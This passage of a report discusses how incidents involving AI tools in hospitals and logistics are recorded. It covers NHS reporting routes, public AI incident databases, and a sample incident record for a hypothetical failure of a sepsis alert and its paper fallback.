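The ranking is therefore expert judgement about what needs attention. ECRI says its topics aren't necessarily the most frequently reported or the most harmful, so it would be wrong to cite digital darkness as the second most common technology failure in hospitals. The entry also covers the loss of electronic systems in general, so it supports the case for downtime planning but doesn't show how often AI tools stop working.

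### Incident records outside device regulation

In England, NHS staff record incidents through the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, and can report device problems to the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, through its Yellow Card scheme. A nurse who sees only a late diagnosis may not know that an AI tool put the scan at the back of the queue. Hospitals could more easily connect such incidents to the AI tool by checking incident reports against the hazard logs they keep under DCB0160. These logs should name the tool and any fallback the hospital relies on.

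For other industries, the AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near misses. The OECD has a similar tool, the AI Incidents Monitor, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses in its case for government-run reporting of AI incidents. Both are more likely to include a robotaxi stoppage than a night when warehouse staff had to pick orders from paper lists.

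Accident investigations, such as the review of the 2023 air traffic control failure, give the best account of how a fallback performed. But that review took more than a year, and few hospital or warehouse outages are large enough to justify such an investigation.

Companies publish their own accounts much sooner, and Accurx explained its 2026 outage in useful technical detail. These accounts are most reliable when someone else also kept records, as the city's dispatchers did during the San Francisco blackout.

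### What a useful incident record would contain

A record should show whether a fallback existed, whether anyone started it, whether it worked and how long each step took. The example below uses the hypothetical sepsis alert and invented times.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed? | The alert kept running but gave scores that were too low |
| Did a fallback exist? | Yes: observations every four hours, scored on paper; last tested seven weeks earlier |
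| When did the fault begin? | 01:10, according to the log |
| Who noticed, and when? | The automatic monitor, at 01:40 |
| Who started the fallback, and when? | The duty manager, at 01:50 |
| When was it running everywhere? | 02:25, when the last of four wards began |
| Did the override work? | Yes, but one ward still showed old scores for 15 minutes |
| Did the fallback work? | Partly: one patient with a high score waited 50 minutes for a doctor, against a limit of 30 |
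| Did anything else fail from the same cause? | No |
| When did the AI return? | 09:30, after checks on stored cases and recent charts |
| Was anyone harmed? | No |

The fallback was running 75 minutes after the first wrong score, within the hospital's 90-minute objective. The record also includes two weaknesses, the old scores on one ward and the shortage of doctors, that would be missing from a report marked "malfunction, no harm".

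Babic and colleagues want device makers to report quarterly on changes to their training data, the settings in which people use their devices, and performance. That could expose more silent failures, but makers usually don't know how a ward coped. Hospitals and logistics companies have to record this themselves, and they should do so every time a fallback takes over, including when it works. If 30 hospitals with similar fallbacks each recorded two real outages in a year, they would together have 60 cases, as many as one hospital would get from five years of monthly drills.
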